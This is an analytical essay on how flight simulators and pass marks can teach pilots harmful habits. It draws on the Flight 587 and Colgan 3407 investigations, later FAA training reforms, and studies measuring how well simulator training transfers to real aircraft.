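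In *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, Ivey noted that pilots did not know about the third step. Instructors told them to react quickly, and one, who had also trained the first officer, said in a briefing that a quick reaction might prevent an excessive roll. A quick reaction could not do so while the controls were off, but a pilot who was already holding them hard over when they came back on would presumably recover soonest.

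Switching off the controls made sense because a pilot who stopped the roll at 30° would never get to practise recovering from 90°. But the delay existed only in the simulator, and the story about the heavy jet made it easy for pilots to blame the delay on the wake.

The FAA's routine checks were unlikely to catch the problem because inspectors compared simulators with data from test flights, and manufacturers had supplied none for these extreme manoeuvres. American said its exercises stayed within the range of valid simulator data. Even if they did, a simulator with a perfect model of the aircraft would mislead pilots once the software had disconnected the controls.

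### What a pilot could learn from it

The real wake turbulence encounters that the NTSB reviewed were much milder than the simulator exercise, which could easily lead a pilot to conclude that wake turbulence can throw a large airliner past vertical. In the few reports that pilots of large airliners filed between 1988 and 1999, they usually estimated the maximum bank at 30° or less, and never at more than 60°. The true figures were probably lower still, because pilots tend to overestimate bank angles and may be less likely to report an uneventful encounter. The NTSB knew of no accident in which wake turbulence had caused the pilots of an aircraft as heavy as the A300 to lose control.

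American's A300 training standards manager said more than half of the airline's fleet had been smaller, short-winged jets that a wake might upset. He said the airline never thought a normal wake could upset its larger aircraft. A300 pilots nevertheless heard the story about the heavy jet too.

The exercise could also teach pilots, however conscientious, that the controls do little at first. A pilot who pushed a pedal and saw no response might conclude that the rudder was weak, without getting a chance to see how strongly a real aircraft responds. Since full deflection would shorten the recovery once control returned, the pilot might then conclude that an upset calls for large inputs.

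The exercise resembled the start of the accident closely, as a comparison with the investigators' later run of it shows.

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 587, second wake encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Departure behind a 747 | Departure behind a 747 |
| Speed | About 240 knots | About 240 knots |
| Altitude | 2,000–2,500 feet | About 2,300 feet |
| First roll | About 10° | About 10° further left if uncorrected |
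| Roll the other way | Caused by the software | Caused by the pilot's inputs |
| Early response to the controls | None | Immediate and strong |

The NTSB suggests that when the aircraft rolled sharply right, the first officer may have mistaken the effect of his own correction for that of the wake, because the exercise would have led him to expect a wake to cause such a roll. He would then have applied full left wheel and pedal to counter the roll.

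This doesn't explain why he kept alternating, because the exercise contained only one reversal. The delay between pushing a pedal and seeing the aircraft roll explains that better. The rudder swings the nose first, and the aircraft rolls only as it begins to fly sideways. A pilot who tries to level the wings with the pedals may therefore push too hard, see too much roll a moment later and reverse, which starts the same cycle in the other direction. Engineers call this *aircraft-pilot coupling*.

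### Six pilots try the exercise

In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise in American's training simulator after the program's ground training and a briefing. Each flew it six times. On the first attempt, they knew only that they should recover as the program taught. All six turned the wheel fully and added rudder, and five did both at almost the same time.

The investigators then prescribed four techniques: partial wheel without rudder, full wheel without rudder, full wheel with partial rudder, and full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° with all four, so pilots could learn almost nothing about their technique from the bank angle and could not see from it that full rudder was excessive. Even so, three of the six pilots thought partial wheel without rudder was the worst method, and all six doubted that it gave them enough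 control. Two thought full wheel with full rudder was the worst, because of the danger of overcontrolling.

On the first attempt, three pilots recovered before the bank reached 90°, while the other three reached between 108° and 114°. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's statement that no control input could keep the bank below 90°. The starting conditions may explain the difference, since the aircraft was typically already banked 20° left on the first attempt, while later attempts began in level flight. In any case, the exercise was somewhat less rigid than the NTSB's analysis implies.

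On the last attempt, when the pilots could choose their own technique, most used nearly full wheel and partial rudder. Their inputs were slightly smaller than on the first attempt, and they typically waited at least a second before adding rudder. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the exercise quickly taught people to make larger inputs. But these pilots were investigating a crash caused by excessive rudder, they knew what was coming, and five of them noticed at some point that the controls were not responding. The test is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary airline pilot learned from the simulator, though it is good evidence of how the simulator behaved.

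It also revealed an unintended fault. At 240 knots, the real aircraft should limit pedal travel to 7.9°. When the six pilots applied full rudder in the simulator, the pedals travelled between 10.3° and 18.9°, about 1.3 to 2.4 times as far. Some of the pilots did not feel the pedal pass a stop. Investigators had measured the pedals in an A300-600 in early 2002. They repeated the measurements in the simulator in April 2003 and traced the difference to software that made the simulated rudder cables too stretchy.

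A pilot used to those pedals might expect them to travel a long way at 240 knots. In the aircraft, the same push would reach full rudder much sooner.

### The warnings of 1997

More than four years before the crash, people inside and outside American had objected to how the program taught pilots to use the rudder. On May 12, 1997, the pilots of another American A300, Flight 903, swung the rudder from side to side while recovering from a stall near Florida, which loaded the fin to about 1.5 times its limit. Ten days later, one of the airline's A300 technical pilots wrote to Airbus that the AAMP instructor was teaching pilots to control roll with the rudder in wake turbulence.

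That same month, an American flight operations director wrote in a memorandum to the airline's chief pilot that he had "grave concerns" about the program. He called it "exceptionally dangerous" to teach pilots to control roll mainly with the rudder at a high angle of attack (when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, as it does near a stall). He also warned that the simulators did not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour accurately and would probably give pilots false confidence.

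In August, representatives of Airbus, two Boeing divisions and the FAA sent American a joint letter. They called the program "excellent" but objected to its "excessive emphasis" on the rudder. They wanted pilots to use full aileron first and add rudder only if the aircraft did not respond.

American's chief pilot replied in October that the airline did not advocate "rudder first" or "rudder only". He said the program taught pilots to apply rudder smoothly, and only when the ailerons and spoilers were not enough. In a training videotape dated that December, the instructor approved of a little rudder but warned that jamming in full rudder was "the spin entry procedure". The airline added a closing segment to the tape to repeat that pilots should use small amounts of rudder.

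The course materials contain evidence for both sides. The booklet that the first officer received in early 1997 advised applying the rudder smoothly, but also described it, in capital letters, as the most effective roll control at higher angles of attack. Its advice on wake turbulence included the line "High AOA maneuvering = RUDDER". Instructors also told classes that full rudder could be appropriate in some extreme situations. None of this advice included swinging the rudder from one limit to the other.

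The dispute continued after the crash. Sobie, who covered the 2002 public hearing for FlightGlobal, reported that American denied its instructors would have taught such excessive inputs, while the pilots' union insisted the crew had flown as trained.

The 1997 warnings only partly anticipated the Flight 587 accident. They mostly concerned slow flight near a stall, but Flight 587 was flying at 240 knots and was not close to stalling. The critics questioned the simulators' accuracy, but none of the letters the NTSB describes mentions simulators switching off the pilot's controls.

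### The first officer and the rudder

A Boeing 727 captain told investigators about a 1997 flight with the same first officer. After a brief wake encounter, the first officer "stroked the rudder pedals 1-2-3". The captain had his feet on the pedals and thought the first officer had pushed them all the way. When the captain objected, the first officer insisted that the AAMP had taught him to do this. The captain disagreed and told him to review the material.

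That flight took place around the beginning of September. The first officer had attended the program's ground school in March but did not fly its simulator exercises until November. The simulator therefore cannot have started the habit, but it might have strengthened it. He had AAMP simulator training four times before the accident, most recently in December 2000.

The captain's story suggests that the first officer's use of the rudder came from either the ground school or his own temperament. The first officer had reacted strongly to another wake in 1997, abandoning a landing approach when the NTSB thought he didn't need to. But other pilots described his flying as smooth and accurate, and he was not the only pilot to use the rudder in an upset. In a study of 33 uncommanded upsets, most involving wake turbulence, pilots had used the rudder in 11. The captain's account is also uncertain,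 because he did not report the incident at the time and the flight engineer remembered a discussion about piloting but no violent rudder movements.

The aircraft itself may have made the error easier. As an A300-600 flies faster, the pilot needs less pedal travel and less force to reach full rudder. At 240 knots, the pedals reached their stops after about 30% of the movement that the first officer had needed when he checked them on the ground. He may have thought he was using a third of the available rudder when he was using all of it. American had not taught its pilots that the travel shrank with speed. The A300-600 also had the lightest pedals at 250 knots of the airliners the NTSB compared.

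Board member Carol Carmody, joined by Richard Healing, thought the NTSB's final wording gave the rudder design too much weight. She argued that investigators had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before his AAMP training, and that the rudder system had not been an issue in about 16 million hours of testing and operation until an AAMP-trained pilot flew it.

Her point about the timing is fair, but her argument from the 16 million hours is less convincing. Airbus's records list six events in which the crew used the rudder pedals and the fin of an A300-600 or the related A310 exceeded its limit load. Three happened in 1989, 1991 and 1994, before the program existed. In the 1991 event, an A310 flown by the German airline Interflug reached 1.55 times the limit load. Older A300s, which had a different rudder system, had no such events in nearly ten million flight hours. Six events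 are too few for precise comparisons, and some involved stalls or a malfunction, but they show that pilots could overload these fins without American's training.

### Findings and probable cause

The NTSB was more cautious about the simulator exercise than about the classroom teaching. It stated flatly that the ground school encouraged pilots to use rudder to help control roll, and that the first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence. It said only that the exercise might have made wake turbulence seem more dangerous to him than it really is, and that it could also have led him to associate wakes with aggressive recoveries and to develop techniques that would surprise him in a real aircraft.

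The board determined that the probable cause of the accident was the separation of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the rudder system's characteristics and "elements of" the AAMP as contributing factors, without saying which elements. Staff had listed the AAMP first in their draft, and Carmody dissented because the board reversed the order.

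Robert Benzon, who led the investigation, was similarly cautious, saying that the exercise "could have provided negative training", according to the aviation trade publication AIN (2007). Later writers have been less careful. One of the two contributing factors was the design of the real aircraft's rudder system, but Myers, Starr and Mullins (2018) write in *Flight Simulator Fidelity, Training Transfer, and the Role of Instructors* that both related to simulator training and its realism.

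The caution was justified. The NTSB uses "negative training" to mean training that causes negative transfer, and nobody can know how this first officer would have flown without the exercise. Thousands of other American Airlines pilots went through the same program, but the board had no data comparing their rudder use with that of similar pilots who hadn't. Such comparisons are rare. The match between the exercise and the accident makes it plausible that the training taught him a harmful habit, but the 1997 flight shows that he may already have had it.

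### What changed in training

American kept the exercise but removed its most misleading features. The instructor now puts the simulator into an unusual position, freezes it and discusses the situation with the pilot, who then takes over and recovers. Instructors no longer describe the exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet. The airline's ground school also began covering the shrinking pedal travel and warning that a pilot should need only a little rudder, if any, to recover from a roll. In 2004, manufacturers and airlines revised their shared training guide to say there is "no situation that will require rapid full-scale control deflections" from side to side.

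The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, noted that other airlines' programs had similar shortcomings. The board asked for national guidance to prevent negative training. It also suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because it was less likely to teach them something false.

The FAA eventually took a different approach, and now requires US airlines to teach upset recovery in an advanced full-motion simulator. Its *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) encourages them to use the most realistic one available. The guidance, first issued in 2015, also tells airlines to make sure the simulator has been evaluated for these manoeuvres, and warns that negative transfer could otherwise occur. It defines negative transfer as wrongly applying something learned in training to real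 flights, which is looser than the NTSB's definition of negative training. An investigator could identify such a mistake without knowing how the pilot would have performed untrained.

Instructors must now learn the limits of simulation, and upset training concentrates on prevention, whereas older courses mainly taught recovery. The training became mandatory for US airlines in March 2019, and there is separate guidance for stalls. Pilots train until they meet completion criteria, but the FAA tells airlines not to test upset recovery in the proficiency checks that pilots must pass.

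## Habits taught by pass marks and predictable emergencies

The simulator exercise that investigators examined after the Flight 587 crash could mislead pilots because it disconnected their controls. But a grading rule can teach a bad habit even in a simulator that behaves just like the aircraft. For years, US airlines graded pilots' stall recoveries partly on how little altitude they lost, even though recovering from a full stall requires lowering the nose and losing altitude.

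### Grading stall recoveries by altitude

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to reduce that angle, normally by pushing the control column forward. Many airliners have a *stick shaker*, which rattles the column as a warning before the wing stalls. Some also have a *stick pusher*, which moves the column forward if the angle keeps increasing.

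Airline pilots rarely practised full stalls. In the usual exercise, called an approach to stall, they slowed the simulated aircraft until the stall warning came and then recovered. At that point the wing has not yet stalled, and most turbine aircraft can accelerate on full power with only small changes in pitch. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the accident report on Colgan Air Flight 3407, accepts that pilots can recover this way with little loss of altitude. After a full stall, however, the engines may not overcome the extra drag, and the pilot has to lower the nose first.

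A pilot can pass every check by adding power and holding altitude, and never learn that this won't work in a full stall. This can happen even in an accurate simulator, because the exercise ends before a full stall.

At Colgan, instructors told pilots to stay within 100 feet of their assigned altitude throughout the recovery. Some of the airline's examiners failed anyone who strayed further, while others treated the limit as a guide to what "minimal" altitude loss meant. The NTSB says the FAA's test standards used to require the 100-foot limit, but the 1995 and 2001 editions give no figure for stalls and allow "only the acceptable altitude or airspeed loss". Both editions set a 100-foot tolerance for other tasks, such as steep turns. Instructors may have borrowed the limit from those tasks, unless another edition applied it to stalls.

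The FAA's *Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards (PTS) Language* (July 2010) warned airlines that some training programmes were wrongly stressing level altitude or setting an arbitrary limit in feet. The agency had meant "minimal loss of altitude" to depend on the circumstances, including the aircraft's weight and bank angle. Examiners can measure 100 feet much more easily than "minimal", which may be why the number caught on.

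Some training materials told pilots outright to keep the nose up. The captain of Flight 3407 had previously flown for Gulfstream International Airlines, whose stall instructions for the Beechcraft 1900 included the line "DO NOT lower or allow the nose to fall". The nose would already be about 10° up at the stall warning.

In a post quoted by III Corps (2009) on an airline pilots' forum, a user called Sniper recalled that it was accepted practice at another airline to get around the 100-foot limit by gaining about 50 feet just before the stick shaker went off. If the stick pusher then activated, the pilot could lose 150 feet before failing instead of 100. This deliberately exploits the score, since the extra 50 feet doesn't make the pilot any better at recovering. The account is an anonymous recollection about an unnamed airline, and nobody seems to have checked how common the trick was.

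### The crash of Flight 3407

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400, a twin-engine turboprop, crashed into a house while approaching Buffalo, New York. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

The crew had left a switch set for icing conditions, which made the stick shaker go off at a higher speed than usual, but had selected an approach speed for an aircraft without ice. As the aircraft slowed, neither pilot reacted to the low-speed warning, which was visible on the airspeed display for 18 seconds. The stick shaker then went off and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The aircraft had not stalled and was still fast enough to recover easily.

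Within a second, the captain pulled the column back. He then added power, but not full power. The wing stalled, and the stick pusher activated three times. He pulled against it each time, which took 80 pounds of force at first and 66 pounds to sustain. He never moved the column forward of neutral after the first warning. The first officer retracted the flaps without being asked, which made the stall worse.

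The investigators simulated what would have happened if the captain had responded differently. If he had added power without moving the column, the aircraft would still have stalled. With suitable pitch inputs, it could have held its altitude on no more power than he used. The kind of recovery that Colgan graded would therefore have worked that night if the captain had flown it properly.

### What the NTSB blamed

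The captain appears to have been desperate not to lose altitude. The NTSB wrote that he responded as trained when he added power, apparently to maintain altitude. It also warned that practising approaches to stalls might harm a pilot's response to a full stall, and called altitude loss an inappropriate way to judge whether a pilot can recognise and handle one.

But the NTSB did not conclude that the grading rule caused the crash, and none of its 46 findings mentions the rule. It gave the probable cause as the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker. It also found that the way he moved the controls was "inconsistent with his training" and more like the reaction of someone startled and confused.

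| Part of the training | What the NTSB concluded |
|---|---|
| Grading on altitude loss | Unsuitable for judging recovery from a full stall |
| Announced stalls, flown by hand | Did not fully prepare the crew for an unexpected stall |
| No practice with the icing switch on | Left the crew unprepared for an early stall warning |
| Little or no stick pusher training | Pilots need to learn what the pusher does |
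| A video on icing that taught pilots to pull back | The captain was probably not following it, but it could mislead Q400 pilots |

The NASA video described a stall of the tailplane, the small wing at the back of the aircraft, from which a pilot recovers by pulling the column back and reducing flaps. The Flight 3407 crew did both, but the NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately attempting this recovery, because the aircraft had shown none of the symptoms in the video and he had never practised the procedure. The board did find that showing the video to Q400 pilots could result in "negative training", since the Q400 was not susceptible to tailplane stalls, but it did not use that term for the altitude criterion.

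The captain's initial response also doesn't fit a drilled recovery. Colgan taught pilots to call "stall" and advance the power, and its pilots said full power usually required some forward pressure on the column. The captain pulled back before adding power, made no callout and left the autopilot warning sounding. The NTSB thought this suggested he was not following a well-learned habit. He also had a history of failed flight tests and weak instrument flying, and fatigue had probably impaired both pilots.

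After the accident, another Colgan crew let their speed drop and set off the stick shaker while approaching Burlington, Vermont. The captain pushed forward, applied full power and recovered immediately. She had been flying by hand, so she did not also have to deal with the autopilot suddenly disconnecting. Her recovery shows that Colgan's training did not always produce the wrong response, but one case can't show how often it did.

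Other evidence suggests that the problem was not limited to one captain. A Colgan examiner estimated that about 75% of pilots who saw the stick pusher in the simulator tried to override it. In 2004, the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet repeatedly pulled the column back after stall warnings at 41,000 feet. These pilots may have learned to protect their altitude, or they may have instinctively resisted a sudden drop of the nose. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare pilots trained under the altitude rule with similar pilots trained without it.

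Colgan destroyed its paper grading forms after entering the results in a computer, so the investigators could confirm that the captain had passed his stall checks but could not see how he had flown them.

The NTSB's evidence supports only the claim that the grading rule was a poor test and could have encouraged the wrong instinct. Airline Pilot Central's *Stick Pusher Stall Training* goes further and argues, perhaps correctly, that one mistake doomed the flight and that the aviation community had probably taught the captain to make it.

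### What replaced the altitude criterion

In August 2012, the FAA's *Stall and Stick Pusher Training* (2012), also known as Advisory Circular 120-109, told airlines to stop judging these recoveries by altitude loss. It eliminated recovery exercises that emphasised losing little or no altitude and immediately applying maximum thrust. Examiners should instead check that the pilot:

1. recognises the stall or its warning promptly;
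2. applies the recovery procedure correctly, starting by reducing the wing's angle to the air;
3. recovers without exceeding the aircraft's limits.

Pilots should now treat the first warning as if the aircraft had fully stalled, so that they don't have to decide in a few frightening seconds whether the wing has stalled. The FAA also warned instructors that some pilots might have to "unlearn" the recovery they had practised.

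The FAA replaced the circular in November 2015 with a revised version, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training*, which it updated in January 2017. The 2015 version kept the rule against a fixed altitude limit and added instructor-guided practice in full stalls. US airlines had to provide full stall training by March 2019.

The new criteria are better because examiners assess how the pilot recovers. A pilot who holds altitude by keeping the nose too high should now fail, even if the aircraft recovers. The criteria also require more judgment from examiners, who have to decide whether a response was prompt and allow for conditions such as weight and altitude. The 2012 guidance encouraged realistic scenarios, such as a stall with the autopilot on, but still let examiners test the recovery as an isolated manoeuvre, so the check may not surprise the pilot.

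### Emergencies that pilots expect

Regulators standardise checks so that examiners hold every pilot to the same requirements. Pilots therefore know much of what is coming. The 1995 and 2001 standards called for three approaches to a stall, usually one each in the take-off, cruise and landing configurations, with one of the three in a turn. In Colgan's take-off version, the pilot set up the stall by slowing from 180 knots with the engines idling and beginning a 20° turn at 120 knots, and so hardly needed to recognise it.

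Preparing for such a check is legitimate, since airlines want pilots to know these procedures well. But a pass shows only that the pilot can carry out the right response once the problem is obvious. In flight, the pilot must first notice the problem and work out what it is.

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much this matters in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that are standard in training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the familiar training form and in a less predictable form, closer to how they might arise in flight.

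The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but less appropriately and very differently from one another when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study, links the study to recent fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned in training.

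The same pilots faced both predictable and unexpected emergencies, so differences in ability can't explain the result. It is good evidence that passing a predictable check overstates how well a pilot will handle a surprise, but weaker evidence that predictable training caused the poor responses, because an unexpected emergency is harder for anyone. Showing that the training caused them would require a second group of pilots who had trained with surprises.

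The NTSB had already suspected something similar at Colgan. It gave three possible reasons for the captain's apparent confusion, all connected with simulator training. He had practised stalls that he knew were coming, he had flown them by hand, and he had not practised with the icing switch on. None of these involves altitude loss, so removing the 100-foot limit would not have fixed them. The board recommended training with unexpected, fully developed stalls that involve the autopilot disconnecting.

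### When a drilled response fits and when it doesn't

Drilled responses can also save lives. In *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, the former NASA test pilot Ranaudo (2018) describes taking off into cloud in 1983 with 17 passengers in a Grumman turboprop. The right engine began to surge a few hundred feet up. He had practised this emergency in a simulator for years, so he reacted automatically, shut down the engine and landed safely using the other one. He had little time to think, and the real emergency closely matched the exercise.

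A drilled response becomes dangerous if a different problem triggers it. One of the training experts Pennings and colleagues interviewed gave an example involving V1, the highest speed at which a pilot can begin to abandon a take-off and still stop on the runway. Examiners checked that pilots reacted within about a second when an engine failed before V1, and pilots practised this so often that it became automatic.

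According to the expert, 90% of pilots also abandoned the take-off when a tyre burst in real life. This was the wrong response because a burst tyre can halve the aircraft's braking capacity, so the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. The expert said the aircraft could never stop in time, but that presumably depends on its speed and how much runway is left.

The 90% figure is one expert's recollection. Pennings and colleagues don't say how many burst tyres it is based on or give a comparison rate for pilots who had not drilled engine failures. A loud bang and a shaking aircraft might make many pilots stop even without the drill. The example still shows how a quick reaction could earn a good grade and later do harm, because a check that contains only engine failures can't test whether a pilot would mistake a burst tyre for one.

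The expert who had learned to rescue a late 737 landing with engine power said instructors often overlook bad habits because they look only at the outcome. In the real aircraft, his technique can make the plane fly again after a bounce. A rule that rewarded gentle touchdowns would reinforce the habit, but an instructor who watched the power levers could correct it.

Tight schedules can teach bad habits, just as grades can. During a simulator session, the same expert once decided that the safest option was to fly to a distant airport near the coast. The instructor agreed but, because time was short, told him to land on a small site in the mountains instead. The expert thought it would have been better to end the exercise once he had made the right decision, because completing the landing could teach a pilot that the worse option was acceptable.

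The experts disagreed about full-stall practice, in which pilots may have to ignore warnings that they should obey immediately in flight. Two thought pilots could tell the difference if an instructor explained it, while three worried that the exercise would teach them to ignore stall warnings. The FAA's 2012 guidance permits ignoring the warnings for demonstrations in training but requires pilots to recover at the first warning during a check. The medical expert described another solution, in which the instructor makes the mistake and then hands over the deteriorating patient, so that the trainee can practise the rescue without rehearsing the error.

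These interviews are useful for finding possible problems but provide little evidence of how common they are. Pennings and colleagues chose the ten experts from their professional network, asked them specifically for examples of negative transfer and took notes instead of recording the conversations. They sent the notes to the experts for checking, which makes misquotation less likely but can't correct any errors in the experts' memories.

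Simulators can also include emergencies that don't occur in reality. Singh (2023), in *Unrealistic Simulator Scenarios & Negative Training*, discusses a fault available in some simulators that blocks two airspeed probes at the same moment and in the same way. As the simulated aircraft climbs, both probes show the same false increase in speed. The flight computer responds to these readings by raising the nose to slow the aircraft, and crews learn to stop this by switching off two of the units that process the air data.

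Singh, an airline training captain, cites an Airbus article to explain that such identical blockages have never occurred in service. With real blockages, the readings would disagree, and the computer would reject them and change its control mode by itself. A crew could perform the taught response perfectly and still be left with a false idea of how the aircraft works. Unlike the problem with the altitude rule, this one comes from the simulated fault, so changing the pass mark would not help.

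### Unpredictable and varied practice

If predictable practice is the problem, instructors could vary the emergencies and stop announcing them. Annemarie Landman, one of the researchers on the interview study, tested this with colleagues in an earlier simulator experiment. Ten pilots had unpredictable and varied practice in handling aircraft control problems, and another ten had more predictable practice. The first group then did better in a test with an unexpected problem, but the groups did not differ significantly in tests without a surprise.

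The second result suggests that the varied training did not noticeably weaken the pilots' ordinary skills, though 20 pilots are too few to rule out a modest loss. Landman and colleagues concluded that such training helps pilots handle unexpected situations in flight, but they tested it in a simulator. They also changed unpredictability and variety together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. An instructor could separate the two by surprising pilots with the same engine failure every time, or by announcing a different failure at the start of each session.

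Pennings and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Landman's group in which practice with either too little or too much variety could lead to negative transfer. They list it with studies from education, not aviation, and don't say how much variety was too much. The effect may occur because learners who always see one version tie their response to its details, while those who see too many never learn what the versions have in common. Too little variety did not clearly harm the students who repeatedly drilled the same virtual ear bone, so the right amount probably depends on the task and on how much the learner already knows.

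The experts interviewed by Pennings and colleagues worried that too much drilling would produce "procedure monkeys" who reach for a checklist when they should be working out what has gone wrong. But they also wanted basic skills to be automatic, because people fall back on old habits under stress. An airline could drill the standard response first, then mix in problems that look similar but need a different one. For example, including a burst tyre among the engine failures would show whether pilots had learned to recognise an engine failure or only to stop when they heard a bang.

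## Measuring whether simulator habits carry over to real operations and aircraft

Landman and her colleagues did not test their pilots in a real aircraft. Aviation researchers who run such tests have two standard formulas for measuring how much the simulator helped.

### The two formulas and what they can hide

Suppose students without simulator training need C hours in the aircraft to reach a set standard, while students who first spend S hours in a simulator need E hours in the aircraft.

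percentage transfer = (C − E) ÷ C × 100%

transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − E) ÷ S

Percentage transfer is the share of flight training time that the simulator saved. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of flight hours saved per simulator hour. Both are negative if the simulator group needs more time in the aircraft than the control group. Some researchers count attempts at a task instead of hours.

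An invented example shows how a good overall result can hide a bad one.

| Invented example | Control group | Simulator group | Percentage transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator practice | None | 4 hours | |
| Procedures in the aircraft | 6 hours | 3 hours | +50% |
| Landings in the aircraft | 4 hours | 5 hours | −25% |
| All flying | 10 hours | 8 hours | +20% |

The ratio is (10 − 8) ÷ 4 = 0.5, so each simulator hour saved half an hour of flying. But the simulator group took an extra hour to learn to land, perhaps because they had learned to judge their height from something that only the simulator's screen shows. Because the group also saved three hours on procedures, the extra hour is visible only when landing results are reported separately.

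The results of the two formulas can also change in opposite directions. If the school doubled the simulator practice to eight hours and this saved one more flight hour, percentage transfer would rise to 30% but the ratio would fall to 0.375.

### Flight training, task by task

*Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* (Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty, 2006) gives a breakdown that could reveal a hidden loss. The researchers randomly assigned 38 beginners at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida to learn either entirely in a Cessna 172 or mostly in a ground trainer built from a real Cessna cockpit, with a 220-degree view and no motion. Students in the trainer group had to perform each task to the official standard in the trainer before they tried it in the aeroplane. Instructors counted how many attempts each student needed in the aeroplane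 to reach the same standard on 34 tasks.

| Task | Attempts in the aeroplane, control group | Attempts in the aeroplane, trainer group | Transfer effectiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | 20.8 | 5.1 | 2.10 |
| Recovery from a power-off stall | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| Circling a point on the ground | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| Diverting to another airport | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.02 |

The ratio was positive for 33 of the 34 tasks, and the trainer group needed significantly fewer attempts on 18. Each practice landing in the trainer saved about two in the aeroplane. The students' own instructors counted the attempts and would have known who had used the trainer, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour, but a drop from 21 landings to five is too large for that bias to explain.

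The one negative result, for diversions, was far from significant. It also reversed when Macchiarella and colleagues took logarithms to make the data less skewed, putting the trainer group slightly ahead. Diversion was one of four tasks that accounted for most of the missing data, which the researchers filled in with group averages.

But the study doesn't show that the trainer was harmless for diversions either. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that the true effect could have been as large as half an attempt in either direction, about a third of the attempts the control group needed. The study could easily have missed a loss as large as the 25% in the invented example.

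The researchers suspected that the trainer's scenery caused the weak result, because it had few landmarks away from the home airport, while a pilot diverting in the real world has plenty. They gave a similar reason for the weak results on low-altitude manoeuvres that students fly by reference to the ground, since the satellite images lost detail at that height. Both reasons explain why students learned little from the trainer, and a student who learns nothing from it starts from scratch in the aeroplane. For the trainer to harm their flying, students would have to learn something wrong from it.

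Cheaper trainers that run on a personal computer have also saved flying time. In *Effectiveness of PC-Based Flight Simulation*, Ortiz (1994) found that students who had trained on one performed significantly better in small Cessnas than a control group. In *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997) found that the savings varied for students learning to fly on instruments. In *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of a Flight Training Device (FTD)*, Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2005) applied both formulas to each instrument task. Students who had used a trainer were ready for their flight checks sooner, but the researchers conceded that they had too few students to demonstrate the benefit convincingly. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest harm on a single task.

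*Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020) describes a 2004 experiment in which 75 pilots took an instrument proficiency check in a personal-computer trainer, a more advanced trainer or an aeroplane. All of them then took a second check in the aeroplane. The three groups' results did not differ significantly, but the first check did not predict how a pilot would do on the second.

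### Virtual reality and home simulators

The newest flight studies use virtual reality headsets, and they are less informative about real flying than their results suggest. In *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Reality-Integrated Flight Training*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared students who earned a private pilot's licence before and after a university added virtual reality to its course (159 before, 421 after). Average flight time fell from 116.0 hours to 99.6, a reduction, or "percentage transfer", of 14%. About 65% of each group passed the flight test on the first attempt, even though the second group had flown less.

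The headsets probably don't account for all of this. If they did, the course's roughly eight scheduled hours of virtual reality would have a transfer effectiveness ratio of about 2, which is very high for a whole course. The later students also received 27 more hours of oral instruction, and if those hours count as part of the extra ground training, the ratio drops to about 0.5. Gu and colleagues did not randomly assign the students, and the earlier group trained between late 2020 and mid-2021, when the pandemic may have caused interruptions. They also report no separate results for landings or any other manoeuvre, so a loss like the one in the invented example would not show up.

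Two studies from the University of New South Wales tested students on a second simulator instead of in an aircraft, a method researchers call *quasi-transfer*. In one, *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation* (Somerville, Lynar and colleagues, 2026), 106 students flew a square pattern on an ordinary computer screen, 60 before practising in a headset and 46 afterwards. Students who had not yet practised stayed within the official limits for height, speed, heading and bank 16.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for those who had.

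In *Enhancing Pilot ‘Mission’ Projection Through a Virtual Reality Flight Simulator* (2026), 41 students flew alongside a runway and tried to finish level with its threshold. The researchers had switched off the display that shows the aircraft's attitude, so students had to look outside. Students stayed within limits 33.3% of the time without headset practice and 51.7% with it. Their average distance from the ideal finishing point fell from about 2,700 to 2,300 feet.

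Both studies used the same joystick and pedals for practice and the test, so some of the improvement may just come from getting used to the joystick. The researchers say their results probably overstate what would carry over to an aircraft. In the smaller study, students' order of arrival determined their group, and the researchers worry that the more organised and motivated students may have ended up in the group that practised first.

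Somerville and colleagues also saw students leaning forward and moving their heads oddly in the headset. They think the students may have been trying to read blurry instruments or relieve discomfort. This could be the start of a simulator-specific habit, but the researchers do not report whether the movements continued without the headset.

They cite one earlier virtual reality study as evidence of significant negative transfer, with an effect of −1.67 standard deviations. Its title describes a comparison between virtual reality and physical simulators for learning a cockpit. If the −1.67 is the gap between those two, people learned less with the headset than with the physical simulator, but they weren't necessarily worse off than with no training. Another earlier study found a benefit of 1.82. Studies that measure such effects in small groups are likely to produce extreme results in both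 directions.

Flight instructors often complain that students who have used home simulators stare at the instruments instead of looking outside, but controlled evidence for this is hard to find. The claim is plausible because a home screen shows only a narrow view outside, while the instruments are sharp and always visible, so a home user can fly accurately without looking out much.

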